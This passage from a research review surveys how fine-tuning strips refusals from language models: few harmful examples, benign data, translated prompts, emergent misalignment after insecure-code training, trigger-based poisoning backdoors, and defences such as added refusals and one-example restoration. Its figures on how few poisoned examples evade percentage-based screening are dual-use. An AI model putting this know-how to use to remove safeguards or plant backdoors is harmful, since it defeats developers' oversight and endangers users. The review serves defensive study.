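| 8 | 0.0148 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.0153 | 11% |

Harmfulness rose at every step, but only by 11% in total, while the predicted preference score fell from 0.977 to 0.961. Variety therefore seems to help slightly, but two categories were nearly as effective as ten. The table has no score for the model before training, so we can't tell how much of the full effect the two categories produced. Yang and colleagues also report no repeat runs, so even the steady rise could be partly due to chance.

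### Other languages and longer conversations

The training examples were all in English. To test other languages, Yang and colleagues translated their 200 held-out questions with Google Translate. The violation rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | French, before | French, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 19.5 | 98.5 | 19.0 | 92.5 |
| Baichuan 2 13B Chat | 7.0 | 88.0 | 17.5 | 97.0 |

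Harmful training in English removed most refusals in both languages. Before any harmful training, Llama 2 refused every question in English but failed to refuse nearly a fifth of the translated ones. Baichuan 2, from a Chinese developer, initially refused more reliably in Chinese than in French, and it kept more of its Chinese refusals after the training.

Carry-over between languages is weaker evidence for a general switch than carry-over between subjects, because a model that can discuss a topic in several languages might well use a newly learned skill in all of them. But in this experiment the translated questions also came from subjects left out of training, so the result is hard to explain by newly learned skills alone.

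Each example also had only one question and one answer, but the loss of refusals persisted in longer conversations. Two annotators continued 30 conversations in which the 13B model had given an unsafe first answer. The model gave another unsafe answer in the second turn in 28 of them, and slightly less often in the third and fourth turns.

### Uneven losses from benign data

After Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the average harmfulness score rose in all 11 categories for both models. The examples came from a collection that covers many subjects, so the experiment had no true held-out categories, but it does allow a comparison between different types of training data.

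The scores also rose in all 11 categories after training on the 10 examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful. This result is hard to explain with the skills hypothesis, because the examples had no harmful answers to learn from.

Benign data had a less even effect across categories. Qi and colleagues found that malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than the others. The pattern held for both models and all the benign datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 30 requests per category. They suggested that the developers' safety data might have covered some subjects better than others, or that the pretraining text might explain the difference.

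A model can lose its refusals unevenly across categories even if a single mechanism controls them all. For example, a model might refuse when an internal score is above zero, and the score might typically be 1 for malware and 3 for violence. Training that lowers every score by 2 would remove the refusals about malware but leave those about violence, while lowering every score by 5 would remove both. Benign data might lower the scores less than harmful data does. On this account, the order in which categories fail depends on how firmly the model refused them before fine-tuning, rather than on what it learned from the new data.

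### One prompt and 44 categories

The most extreme test of narrow training came from Microsoft in February 2026. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained 15 open models on a single prompt that asked for an alarming fake news story. Microsoft notes that the prompt does not mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content. The models came from six families and had 7 to 20 billion parameters.

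The researchers used reinforcement learning, so each model trained on many of its own answers to the one prompt rather than on a single harmful example. The experiment is still a good test of whether training on one kind of harm removes refusals for others, because all the training concerned the same request.

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after training for seven of the models.

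| Model | SORRY-Bench | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.2 → 93.0 | 0.2 → 93.7 | 0.2 → 45.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 → 97.5 | 5.0 → 95.0 | 2.2 → 72.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 → 83.9 | 0.6 → 89.0 | 0.6 → 54.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3 → 76.4 | 4.8 → 82.9 | 17.5 → 63.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 47.0 → 96.8 | 3.1 → 97.1 | 11.6 → 63.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct | 30.5 → 98.2 | 0.8 → 91.2 | 7.6 → 61.2 |
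| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.8 → 96.8 | 49.6 → 80.8 | 34.3 → 65.2 |

After training, the 15 models complied with between 76.4% (Gemma 3 12B) and 98.2% of SORRY-Bench requests. Some of the other models already complied with many requests before training, so their high final rates are weaker evidence of the training's effect. The StrongREJECT figures are lower partly because that test also scores how specific and convincing an answer is. GPT-OSS 20B refused almost nothing after training, but many of its answers were evidently not very useful.

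Russinovich and colleagues published results for GPT-OSS 20B in each of the 44 SORRY-Bench categories, which have ten requests each. Before training, the model complied with no requests in 25 categories. Afterwards, it complied with at least six in every category. Compliance was lowest for sexual crimes and the exposure of personal information (60%), followed by terrorism (70%), then property crimes, self-harm, intellectual property and crimes involving children (80%).

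With only ten requests per category, some of these differences are probably noise. But if the true rate were 93% in every category and the requests were independent, two or more categories would score 60% or lower only about 1% of the time. So the model probably kept somewhat more of its refusals on some subjects than on others.

The researchers also trained the models on part of AdvBench, which has a much wider range of requests. They multiplied the attack success rate by the share of general ability that each model retained. This combined score averaged 81% after training on the wider set and 79% after training on the single prompt. As in Yang and colleagues' category experiment, more variety made little difference.

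Training on the one prompt also changed how a model described harm. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate 100 SORRY-Bench requests from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful). After training, the average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. They interpret this as a change in a shared notion of harmfulness, not in separate rules for each subject. But a rating is also an answer to a user, so a model trained to be more permissive might give lower ratings without any change in how it recognises harm internally.

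### Evidence for separate refusals

Other results suggest that training on some kinds of harm does not fully remove refusals for others. The Llama 2 70B model that Lermen and colleagues trained kept more of its refusals about copyright, the subject missing from its training data, than about other subjects.

In image generators, the effect of training on one kind of harm is more clearly limited to that kind. Russinovich and colleagues trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on 200 prompts for sexual images. The share of harmful images on new sexual prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%, while the increases for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that a language model already has the knowledge to answer most harmful requests once it stops refusing. An image generator may never have learned to draw some kinds of harmful content, or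 safety tuning may have partly removed the ability. It would then have to learn each kind separately, much as the skills hypothesis predicts.

Two newer studies looked for shared and separate mechanisms inside language models without fine-tuning them on harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used pruning, which disables selected weights. The researchers used requests from one category of harm to choose which weights to disable, then tested the pruned model on another category. They removed any overlap between the two categories with a judge model and then manual checks, a stricter separation than in the 2023 experiment. They concluded that models use a shared mechanism to produce different types of harmful answers.

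*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026), by contrast, suggests that a model may have specific signals that lead it to refuse some subjects, as well as a general one. The study took the internal signal for each category of harm and subtracted the part it shared with harm in general. The remainder could still make a model refuse, though the strength of this effect varied between models. The specific signals could also strengthen the general one in later layers, so the two are not fully independent. The study covered three models of similar size and detected refusals by phrase matching, so it can't show how common this arrangement is.

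The evidence from language models suggests that training on one kind of harm weakens refusals mostly across the board, with some differences between subjects. An attacker who wants answers on a particular subject therefore often doesn't need harmful examples on that subject. A fine-tuning service that screened uploads only for the most dangerous subjects would leave a large gap, because examples of milder harms can also weaken refusals on the dangerous ones.

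### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of spread, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A revised account appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment and lost refusals as related but distinct failures. In one example, a user wants to make money quickly and the model suggests violence. The user has not asked for anything harmful, so the model has nothing to refuse. A model that had only lost its refusals would normally give ordinary advice here, and would help with a violent plan only if the user asked for one.

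Betley and colleagues tested this difference by comparing their insecure-code models with versions of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models accepted harmful requests much more often but rarely gave malicious answers to the ordinary questions. The insecure-code models gave malicious answers more often, even though they still refused many harmful requests.

The original rates of misaligned answers depend heavily on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked after seeing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

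Domingues and colleagues tried to measure this more precisely with a benchmark of 3,202 test items on eight kinds of behaviour, run on eight open models and 13 training datasets. They leave out any item on the same subject as the training data. Refusals count as good answers on four of the behaviours, including dangerous content and abuse, so a loss of refusals alone could raise the misalignment rates for those four. They exclude refusals from the calculation for the other four (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination), so an increase there is harder to explain by greater compliance. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had changed.

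### How many examples emergent misalignment takes

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on 5,400 code examples and compared it with a version trained on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from any damage caused by fine-tuning in general. They used two seeds and tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences.

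GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so with both seeds. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became significantly misaligned with one seed. In the other seven, training on insecure code did not cause broader misalignment by this measure.

Ten harmful examples removed about half of Llama 2 7B's refusals, whereas 5,400 insecure-code examples did not reliably cause emergent misalignment in models many times its size.

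The researchers also tested the models at intervals during training. They used each example only once, in batches of 128, so the step number gives an approximate count of distinct examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to step 8 (about 1,000 examples) with either seed. Qwen3-235B showed none up to step 24 (about 3,100 examples) with one seed and step 12 (about 1,500) with the other. By those steps, the models had learned 75% to 100% of the coding task. Stopping training early could therefore keep most of the intended behaviour without measurably changing the answers to unrelated prompts.

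In these runs, the number of distinct examples rose with the number of training steps, so either could explain the late onset. Betley and colleagues had separated the two by repeating smaller sets of insecure code for more epochs. Models trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned, so repeating examples did not fully make up for having fewer of them. In harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, repeated training on one prompt was enough to remove refusals across many subjects.

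The amount needed also depends on the kind of example. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3 32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data, but never after training on insecure code. Turner and colleagues (2025) also used harmful advice instead of code. One of their datasets contains dangerous answers to health questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that it has 7,049 examples, each paired with one that gives good advice.

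According to Domingues and colleagues, follow-up work by Turner's group found emergent misalignment across model families and sizes, and even with a single rank-1 adapter. The dataset probably explains much of the difference from the insecure-code results, though model size still seems to matter. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their experiment with medical data, the correlation between size and misalignment was stronger.

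### Whether broad misalignment has one cause

A single low-rank change can produce broad misalignment, but different datasets don't necessarily produce the same change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the directions in which training had shifted the internal activations of Olmo, an open model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The shifts from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77. The shifts from bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

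The effect also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers after it. Some of the pattern was apparently already present in the starting model, as with the uneven loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning.

A low rate of misalignment is weak evidence that a model has learned anything from the harmful content in its training data, because harmless data can produce low rates too. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, describes models trained on unusual but harmless preferences. When the training data expressed unpopular tastes in art, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. With scatological preferences, the figure was 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). In another experiment, training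 on explicitly misaligned code had produced a rate of about 4%.

Even within one harmful dataset, examples differ in how they affect the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the harmful examples before training lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which were removed. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so a set chosen for its effect on one model may affect another differently.

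## Harmful examples mixed into benign data

Most of the training sets described so far contained either only harmful examples or none. A real fine-tuning set is more likely to contain a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones, because someone added them or a filter missed them. The loss of refusals might depend on the number of harmful examples or on their share of the set. Anyone who screens training data needs to know which, since 1% is 10 examples in a set of 1,000 but 1,000 in a set of 100,000.

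### What the two hypotheses predict

Suppose an experimenter mixes the same 100 harmful examples at random into two datasets, one with 1,000 examples in total and the other with 10,000, then trains a separate model on each for one epoch with a batch size of 32.

| | 100 in 1,000 | 100 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fraction | 10% | 1% |
| Steps in one epoch | 32 | 313 |
| Expected harmful examples per batch | 3.2 | 0.32 |
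| Batches with at least one harmful example | about 31 | about 86 |

If the number of harmful examples determines how many refusals a model loses, both models should lose about the same share. If the fraction of harmful examples determines it, the second model should behave like one trained on 10 harmful examples in 1,000 and keep many more of its refusals than the first.

A simple calculation suggests that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the data. In plain gradient descent, each step follows the average gradient of its batch, so each example in a batch of 32 has 1/32 of the weight in that step. Over an epoch, the 100 harmful examples contribute 100/32, or about three full steps of harmful training, in either set. The extra benign examples add steps but don't reduce this total.

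The fraction would matter if benign examples undid some of the damage. Suppose each harmful example changes the model by an amount a, and each benign example undoes a small share d of the change so far. With the harmful examples spread evenly through the set, the change left at the end is roughly

change = a × k × (1 − e^(−dN)) / (dN)

When dN is much smaller than 1, this expression is close to a × k, so only the number of harmful examples matters. When dN is much larger than 1, it is close to (a/d) × (k/N), so only the fraction of harmful examples matters. The two hypotheses are then the extremes of a single model, and which one fits better depends on how quickly benign training undoes harmful training.

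Both calculations assume that training covers the whole set. If both runs stopped after 32 steps, the model with the larger set would have trained on only about 10 of its 100 harmful examples. The harmful fraction would then matter only because it determined how many harmful examples the model trained on.

### What benign data does on its own

Benign data can also weaken refusals, so the effect of the harmful examples is the difference between a model trained on the mixed set and one trained on only its benign part. Qi and colleagues measured harmfulness rates for Llama 2 7B Chat of 16.1% after training on Alpaca and 12.1% after training on Dolly, both benign datasets.

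Newer models show losses of a similar size. Goel and colleagues trained their five models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before any fine-tuning, attack success rates on the HEx-PHI requests were between 0.3% and 8.7%. After it, they were between 10.7% and 14.3% for four of the models and 29.0% for Phi-3.5-mini. Standard training on GSM8K also lowered the mathematics scores of four of the models, so the training may have damaged more than refusals.

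In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues found that the loss of refusals depended on the fine-tuning task. The attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, 18.5% after SQL Create (questions paired with database queries) and 30.9% after SAMSum (summaries of conversations). GPT-4.1's rate rose from 0.0% to 12.4% after SQL Create.

This baseline also depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. Without a benign-only run at the same settings, an experimenter could attribute a 20% rate to a few harmful examples when the benign data alone would have produced most of it.

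### Changing the harmful fraction

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five epochs with LoRA. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful (0% to 2%, in steps of 0.5 percentage points). The benign examples were passages from books, with the first part as the prompt and the rest as the answer.

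At their batch size of 4, every run took 6,250 steps, so the number of steps can't explain differences between doses, as it may in the 2023 dose-response curves. The 0% runs also give every model a benign-only baseline. But because the total number of examples is fixed, 1% always means 50 harmful examples. The count and the fraction therefore rise together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

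Bowen and colleagues' main finding was that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster from the same small doses of harmful data. They measured how much each model's harmfulness rose after fine-tuning, using the StrongREJECT score on 50 requests. Gemma 2 was the likely exception, with its larger versions less susceptible. The small differences between model sizes in *RefusalGuard* agree with these results for Gemma 2 but not for Qwen, although *RefusalGuard* tested only two sizes of a newer Qwen series.

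Part of the trend could come from the measure, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, which larger models tend to write. Counting the same models' refusals would show how much of the trend remains.

In 2026, Goel and colleagues trained the same five models on Alpaca mixed with higher fractions of harmful examples, from 1% to 9% of the set. The table gives attack success rates (%) on HEx-PHI after ordinary fine-tuning.

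| Model | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.7 | 75.0 | 62.7 | 76.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.3 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87.3 | 85.0 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Average | 82.4 | 84.2 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 83.1 |

Increasing the fraction of harmful examples from 1% to 9% left the average rate almost unchanged. The rate rose for two models and fell for three. Phi-3.5-mini's results rose and fell by up to 14 points between neighbouring fractions, which looks like noise.

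If the fraction of harmful examples controlled the loss of refusals in this range, the rates should have risen with it. They might have stayed flat because 1% was already enough to produce the full effect. At the study's usual batch size of 8, about one batch in 13 would contain a harmful example at 1%, compared with about half at 9%, so the models evidently didn't need one in most batches. However, over the usual 20 epochs they would also have seen each harmful example 20 times, so fractions below 1% might have worked as well.

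All five models had attack success rates of 96% to 97% after purely harmful training, higher than almost every rate in the table. Dilution by benign answers might explain that gap, but if dilution had a strong effect, the rates should also have changed as the harmful share of the data rose from 1% to 9%.

### The same harmful examples in more benign data

A better test keeps the number of harmful examples fixed and adds benign ones. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by adding the same number of harmful examples to three benign datasets of very different sizes. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

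| Benign dataset | Size | Benign data alone | With 100 harmful | With 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.5 | 99.4 |
| GSM8K | 7,470 | 7.6 | 93.6 | 98.8 |
| SAMSum | 16,000 | 30.9 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| SQL Create | over 70,000 | 18.5 | 96.7 | 99.1 |

If the mixtures included every example in each dataset, the 100 harmful examples made up about 1.3% of the GSM8K mixture, 0.6% of the SAMSum mixture and 0.14% of the SQL mixture. All four rates were within six points of each other, and the SQL mixture had a slightly higher rate than the purely harmful set. The fraction hypothesis predicts the lowest rate for SQL and by far the highest for the purely harmful set. The results for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were similar, with rates between 96.4% and 99.4% for the mixtures with 100 harmful examples.

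In the table, 1,000 harmful examples in SQL Create and 100 in GSM8K make up nearly the same fraction of their mixtures, about 1.4% and 1.3%. The rate was 99.1% with 1,000 examples and 93.6% with 100, a difference of 18 requests out of 330. This suggests that the number of harmful examples matters even when the fraction is similar, though the difference between the tasks could also explain the result.

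These results rule out a simple version of the fraction hypothesis, in which diluting the harmful examples a hundredfold has the same effect as removing 99% of them, but dilution could still have a weaker effect. Without any benign data, Llama 3.1 8B loses about half its refusals with fewer than 10 harmful examples, and 100 are enough to reach the plateau. Dilution could therefore have multiplied the number needed to remove half the refusals several times without lowering the rates in the table much. Zhang and colleagues also don't say how many of the benign examples they used, so the true fractions of harmful examples may have been higher than those given here.

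### A near-constant number of poisoned examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* has the most direct comparison between the effect of the number of poisoned examples and the effect of their share of the training data. However, the researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain phrase.

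Their largest experiments concerned pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with more text for the larger ones, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked the trigger to gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach the model this link, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

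In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. Each training set combined ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with the trigger and harmful answers, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The researchers varied the total size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, trained for one epoch with a batch size of 32, and repeated each configuration five times. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of triggered examples and hardly at all on the amount of other data.

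They also used a program to search for a formula that described the results. For Llama 3.1 8B it was

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of triggered harmful ones. The formula gives the following rates, in per cent.

| Triggered harmful examples | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 61 | 55 | 49 |
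| 30 | 80 | 78 | 76 |

According to this formula, the half-effect point is about 15 harmful examples in a set of 1,000, 17 in a set of 10,000 and 19 in a set of 100,000. Under the fraction hypothesis, it would have risen from 15 to 1,500. The amount of benign data matters most at low doses, but its effect is tiny compared with that of the number of harmful examples.

The formula is only a rough summary. It can't give a rate above 86%, but one model trained on 100 triggered examples in a set of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests. The researchers also warn that many formulas could fit equally well over the range they tested. The measurements still support the same conclusion, and unlike Zhang and colleagues' results, they include doses below the plateau.

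An experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo found the same pattern for a harmless behaviour, switching to German after the trigger. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 triggered examples to raise the success rate above 80%. In a set of 1,000, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 across the learning-rate multipliers tested. The learning rate therefore had a larger effect than a hundredfold change in the amount of benign data.

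### Why a trigger makes a difference

A model with a backdoor still refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, so it has not undergone safety collapse. Goel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 150 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate was 91.7% with the trigger and 4.7% without it.

Removing refusals may take fewer harmful examples than installing a backdoor, because the model doesn't have to learn when to comply. The number needed could well stay nearly constant in both cases as benign data is added, because the benign instructions don't show the model how to answer a harmful request.

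*Poisoning Attacks* also kept the number of refusals equal to the number of triggered harmful answers, so half the answers to harmful requests were refusals however much ordinary data the researchers added. The experiment shows that unrelated data barely weakens the effect of the harmful examples. It didn't test a higher share of refusals, which oppose harmful answers much more directly than recipes or summaries do.

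### When benign data does matter

Benign data can have a much larger effect when it comes after the harmful examples. In the main experiments, the researchers shuffled all the examples together. When they put the harmful requests first instead, the benign data that followed weakened the backdoor, which had almost disappeared after 100,000 examples.

When the harmful requests came at the end of training, the attack still worked well with 100 triggered examples. With 20, it failed after a long run of ordinary data, although 20 were enough to install the backdoor at the beginning. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that the ordinary training had somehow made the behaviour harder to learn.

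These results don't fit the simple model in which benign training gradually undoes harmful training. If 100,000 benign examples undo 95% of a change made at the start, dN is about 3. Under this model, a shuffled set of that size would need about three times as many harmful examples as a small one, but the fitted formula gives only about a quarter more. In a shuffled set, harmful examples appear until near the end, and each may restore a partly forgotten behaviour more easily than the first ones taught it.

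Spreading harmful examples out may even make each one more effective. In another experiment, the researchers continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch to German after a trigger. When they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, teaching the behavior took more of them in total. They suspect that training must include a certain number of successive steps with poisoned data. In the example at the start of this section, the 100 harmful examples appear in about 31 batches in the smaller set and 86 in the larger one. If the number of such steps matters, spreading the examples over more batches could partly offset the effect of diluting them.

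Training on ordinary instructions made the backdoor's triggered behaviour fade, but the same kind of training also weakens an aligned model's refusals. More benign data might therefore restore few or no refusals after harmful fine-tuning without a trigger.

None of these studies separately varied the number of harmful examples without a trigger, their fraction of the data, and the number of training steps. An experiment could do this by mixing about 10 such examples, close to the half-effect point, into benign sets of 100 to 100,000 examples from a single source. Each size would need several seeds and a benign-only run for comparison. The experiment would also have to vary the number of steps independently of how many times the model sees each harmful example, because either could change as the set grows.

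### Screening data by percentage

The evidence suggests that the number of harmful examples matters more than their fraction, at least when the examples are shuffled and the benign data is unrelated to harmful requests. A rule that accepts any dataset with less than 1% harmful examples is therefore a poor safeguard, especially for large datasets. It would allow up to 9 harmful examples in a set of 1,000, 99 in a set of 10,000 and 999 in a set of 100,000. Zhang and colleagues measured a nearly complete collapse of refusals at a harmful fraction that may have been as low as 0.14%.

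A filter has to be judged by the number of harmful examples it misses as well as the percentage it catches. If a set of 100,000 examples contains 1,000 harmful ones, a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 50, or about 0.05% of the set. In a set without benign data, 50 harmful examples were enough to bring Llama 2 7B Chat to its plateau.

Checking a random sample of the data can easily miss a small number of harmful examples. If 100 of 10,000 examples are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance of finding none. If 100 of 100,000 are harmful, the chance is 90%. Testing the model on its intended task doesn't expose the problem either. Adding 100 harmful examples to GSM8K changed Llama 3.1 8B's math accuracy from 84.9% to 84.7%, while its attack success rate rose from 7.6% to 93.6%. Measuring the fine-tuned model's refusals would reveal that change, provided the tester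 knows roughly how the benign data alone would have affected them.

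## Removing refusals compared with restoring them

Yang and colleagues put the number of safety examples used to train Llama 2 Chat at 100,000, and they removed its refusals with 100 harmful examples. This thousandfold difference compares building refusals in the first place with removing them, so it doesn't show how hard they are to restore. In one recent study, a single example was enough to restore refusals to a model that had lost them.

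### Building, removing and restoring

The 0.1 million examples were used to train refusals into a model that had none. Removing most of those refusals takes roughly 10 to 100 harmful examples. The effort of restoring them has to be measured separately, because a model that has lost most of its refusals differs from one that never had alignment training. The former still follows instructions, and a short run of harmful training may have moved each of its weights only slightly from the aligned value.

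Building refusals into a model doesn't always require the full process that Meta and OpenAI used. According to Qi and colleagues, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) took the first Llama model, which had no alignment training, and made it safer with supervised fine-tuning alone. They trained it on Alpaca mixed with some safety data, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals.

### Mixing refusals into the training set

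Qi and colleagues tested whether refusals could prevent a collapse by mixing the safety data from that experiment into three of the sets they had used to train GPT-3.5 Turbo: the 100 harmful examples, the 10 examples with no explicitly harmful content, and Alpaca. The table gives harmfulness rates in per cent, with the number of added refusals in brackets.

| Training set | Original model | No refusals added | Refusals added |
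|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 72.1 (10), 26.4 (50), 23.0 (100) |
| 10 examples, not explicitly harmful | 0.0 | 87.3 | 43.3 (3), 40.0 (5), 13.0 (10) |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 21.8 (250), 19.7 (500), 22.1 (1,000) |

When refusals were added to the 100 harmful examples, the first 10 lowered the rate by 20 points, the next 40 by 46, and the last 50 by only 3. With 100 of each, the model was much closer to its original rate than to the rate without refusals, though it still gave fully harmful answers to 76 of the 330 requests. Offsetting one harmful example therefore did not take a thousand refusals, since at that ratio 100 refusals would have made no visible difference.

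Adding three refusals halved the rate for the 10 examples without explicitly harmful content. With Alpaca, adding 1,000 refusals did no better than adding 250, and the three rates with added refusals differ by at most eight requests.

The mixtures never brought the model back to its original rate. Qi and colleagues expected this, because OpenAI had aligned the original model with reinforcement learning and the mixtures used only supervised training. Another possible reason is that the harmful examples stay in the set throughout the run, so every epoch trains the model both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse them.

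### Eleven refusals and a secret prompt

In *BackdoorAlign*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to get more protection from fewer refusals. They added 11 refusals to the same 100 harmful examples, one for each category in Qi and colleagues' test set. In one version, they also placed a secret prompt of 150 random tokens before the system prompt in each refusal example. The provider then adds this secret prompt to every conversation with the fine-tuned model. The method works like a backdoor, except that the trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests instead of answering them. Since the harmful examples lack the secret prompt, they may strengthen the link between the prompt and refusing.

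The table shows attack success rates, in per cent.

| Model | Original | No refusals added | 11 plain refusals | 11 refusals with secret prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 3.3 | 94.9 | 34.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 14.9 |

Wang and colleagues measured these rates by phrase matching, so the rates aren't directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rates. The 11 plain refusals lowered the rate by 60 points for Llama 2 but only 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of refusals needed to offset 100 harmful examples therefore depends heavily on the model or its training settings.

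The secret prompt works only if the provider controls what comes before each conversation, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public. It also didn't repair other damage from the harmful training. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, fell from 82.5 to 69.8 after that training and was 69.2 with the secret prompt.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues tested the same defence on models trained on SQL Create, a benign dataset. It lowered the attack success rate from 15.4% to 6.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 12.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. It also lowered Llama 2's score on the database task from 99.4 to 91.5. They were comparing it with their own method, which did better on both measures.

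### Restoring refusals with one example

That method restores refusals after the harmful training has finished. Zhang and colleagues paired 256 harmful requests with refusals written by the original Llama 2 7B Chat, then used an algorithm to select one pair. In simplified form, the algorithm minimises

D(π₀ ‖ π_w) on harmful requests + D(π* ‖ π_w) on task requests + λ‖w‖²

Here w marks which candidates to train on. π₀ is the original aligned model, π* is the fine-tuned model, and π_w is the fine-tuned model after further training on the selected candidates. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions differ. The best selection makes the fine-tuned model respond to harmful requests as the original does, while keeping what it learned about its task. The last term, weighted by λ, stabilises the search and favours a small selection.

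The selected example is a general question about getting past security checks, paired with a refusal of two short sentences. The researchers trained each collapsed model on this one example for 10 epochs, which is 10 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00002. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests. The last three columns show the rates after restoration for models that had collapsed after training on 100, 500 and 1,000 harmful examples.

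| Model | Original | Collapsed (100) | Restored (100) | Restored (500) | Restored (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.6 |

Training on one refusal restored refusals about equally well after 100 and 1,000 harmful examples. This isn't surprising, since all three models were already near the plateau at 100. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues restored Llama 2 7B's refusals after training it on 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples, and the restoration training always converged within 10 epochs, as it did for the 13B and 70B versions.

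The method also worked in harder cases. In one, the harmful training set had paired the question used for restoration with a harmful answer, yet Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate still fell from 95.8% to 0.0%. In another, the model had a backdoor. The single refusal did not contain the trigger, but it still lowered the attack success rate on triggered requests from 92.7% to 0.0%.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 10 refusals, the minimum OpenAI's service allows, and its attack success rate fell from 96.4% to 0.0%. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples mixed with 10 refusals, its harmfulness rate was still 72.1%. The models and measures differ, but the gap suggests that refusals are much more effective after harmful training than during it, when the harmful examples counteract them.

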